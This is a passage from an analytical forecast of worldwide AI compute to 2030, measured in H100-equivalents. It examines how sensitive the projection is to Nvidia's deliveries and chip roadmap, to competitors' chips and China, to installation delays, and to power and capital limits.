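The three cases are similar in 2027 because customers will mostly buy products whose specifications and approximate supply are already known. By 2030, the high case is almost six times the low one.

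### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case as it was.

| Change to the middle case | Million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries shrink by 10% a year after 2027 | 410 | −29% |
| Deliveries grow by 30% a year after 2027 | 805 | +39% |
| Nvidia delivers 5 million GPUs in 2027 | 490 | −16% |
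| Nvidia delivers 8 million GPUs in 2027 | 765 | +32% |
| Feynman is 1.5 times as fast as Rubin | 485 | −16% |
| Feynman is 3 times as fast as Rubin | 770 | +33% |
| Feynman arrives a year late | 515 | −11% |
| Rubin Ultra arrives a year late | 580 | 0% |
| Chips stay in use for 4 years | 550 | −5% |
| Chips stay in use for 6 years | 595 | +2% |

The compute estimate depends most on the growth in deliveries, the input on which the roadmap provides the least information. A one-year delay to Feynman, longer than any delay to a recent Nvidia GPU, would lower the estimate by only 11%. In that case Nvidia would keep selling Rubin GPUs for another year, and other companies' chip deliveries would not change.

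Delaying Rubin Ultra would not change the projection, which assumes that the chip has no more 8-bit throughput than Rubin. If Rubin Ultra were 50% faster than Rubin, a one-year delay would reduce the projected total by about 25 million H100-equivalents by 2030, or roughly 4%. Going back to the four-die package would add less compute than its rating suggests, because each package would do twice as much work but also use twice as many dies and memory stacks. If those were scarce, Nvidia could make only about half as many packages.

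Retirement has little effect in the middle case because the oldest chips make up a small share of the total. A five-year life removes everything sold by the end of 2025, which is 20 million of the 600 million H100-equivalents sold by 2030. Retirement would matter as much as Feynman's speed only if chips lasted just three years, which would also remove the 2027 deliveries. Retirement matters more if sales stop growing. In the low case, the chips retired by 2030 make up a sixth of everything sold.

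The choice of number format can affect the total as much as any of these inputs. If the middle case used 16-bit throughput instead of 8-bit, Rubin would count as 4 H100s instead of 8.8. The total for 2030 would fall to about 380 million H100-equivalents, assuming that Feynman is still twice as fast as Rubin and that other companies' chips count the same in both formats. Two forecasts in H100-equivalents are directly comparable only if they use the same number format.

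### Google, Amazon, AMD and China

Nvidia shipped about 65% of the compute in Voronoi's figures for the end of 2025. Google had 976,000 H100-equivalents, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

Google has grown quickly since then. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and has them made. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, it shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the compute of the previous quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia ships 1.9 million H100-equivalents of Rubin every three months, using about a quarter as many chips as Broadcom. Nvidia still sells far more Blackwell than Rubin.

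If other companies delivered as much new compute as Nvidia from 2027, instead of half as much, the middle case would reach about 765 million. But they can't all grow independently of Nvidia, because most of their chips compete with its GPUs for memory and for TSMC's wafers and packaging.

AI compute in China is harder to project. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Huawei's production is still small by comparison, and Epoch relies on other analysts' estimates for it. If the United States allowed Nvidia to sell more GPUs to China, Nvidia's revenue could exceed its forecast, but supply is so tight that many of those GPUs would probably be diverted from other customers.

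### From delivery to operation

The projection counts chips at delivery, but they provide no compute until they are installed and powered. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. The delay after a sale can be longer, because Nvidia can record the sale when it ships to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished rack.

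In the middle case, each quarter of delay would reduce the compute running at the end of 2030 by about 53 million H100-equivalents, or 9%. Delay matters more than chip retirement because the newest chips make up so much of the total.

Delays can be much longer if a site has no power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less. Developers therefore have good reason to pay more for power they can get sooner, such as from their own gas turbines, so a slow grid connection does not necessarily stop a project.

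### Power and money

The middle case adds 550 million H100-equivalents from 2027 to 2030. At Rubin's 2.5 million per gigawatt, these would need 220 gigawatts. If Feynman and competing chips did 50% more work per watt, the requirement would fall to about 170 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's current power use at tens of gigawatts, so operators would have to add several times today's total in four years.

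Power could therefore keep the total below the middle case even if Nvidia delivers every product on time. If operators can bring 30 gigawatts of AI data centers online each year, about what the middle case needs in 2027, they would add 120 gigawatts over four years. That is enough for 300 million new H100-equivalents at Rubin's efficiency. With the chips from 2026 still in use, the total would be 330 million at the end of 2030, closer to the low case than the middle one. The high case would need about 570 gigawatts at the same efficiency, more than the average electricity demand of the United States.

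The middle case is easier to afford if chips keep delivering more computing per dollar. At Bernstein's price, Rubin racks cost about $14,300 per H100-equivalent, so the 70 million H100-equivalents added in 2027 would cost $1 trillion. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, the 212 million added in 2030 would cost about $1.4 trillion, and the 700 million in the high case about $4.5 trillion. These figures exclude buildings and power equipment, but they also assume that other companies' chips cost as much per H100-equivalent as Nvidia's, and some cost less.

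Buyers are close to the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow or raise money from investors, but lenders will want evidence that AI revenue is growing too. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, quadrupling that compute every year would require capital spending to more than double annually. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth.

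### After Feynman

Nvidia hasn't announced anything to follow Feynman, but this makes little difference to the total for 2030. If the company keeps its two-year interval between architectures, the next one would arrive in 2030 and make up only a small part of that year's deliveries. At 5% of deliveries and twice Feynman's throughput, it would add about 7 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of the total. An improved version of Feynman in 2029 could add more, although Blackwell Ultra didn't raise 8-bit throughput and, on current reports, Rubin Ultra doesn't either.

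A forecast for 2032 would depend mostly on chips that Nvidia hasn't described. Even for 2029 and 2030, nearly two-thirds of the new compute in the middle case comes from Feynman, whose throughput is the projection's assumption rather than a figure from Nvidia.
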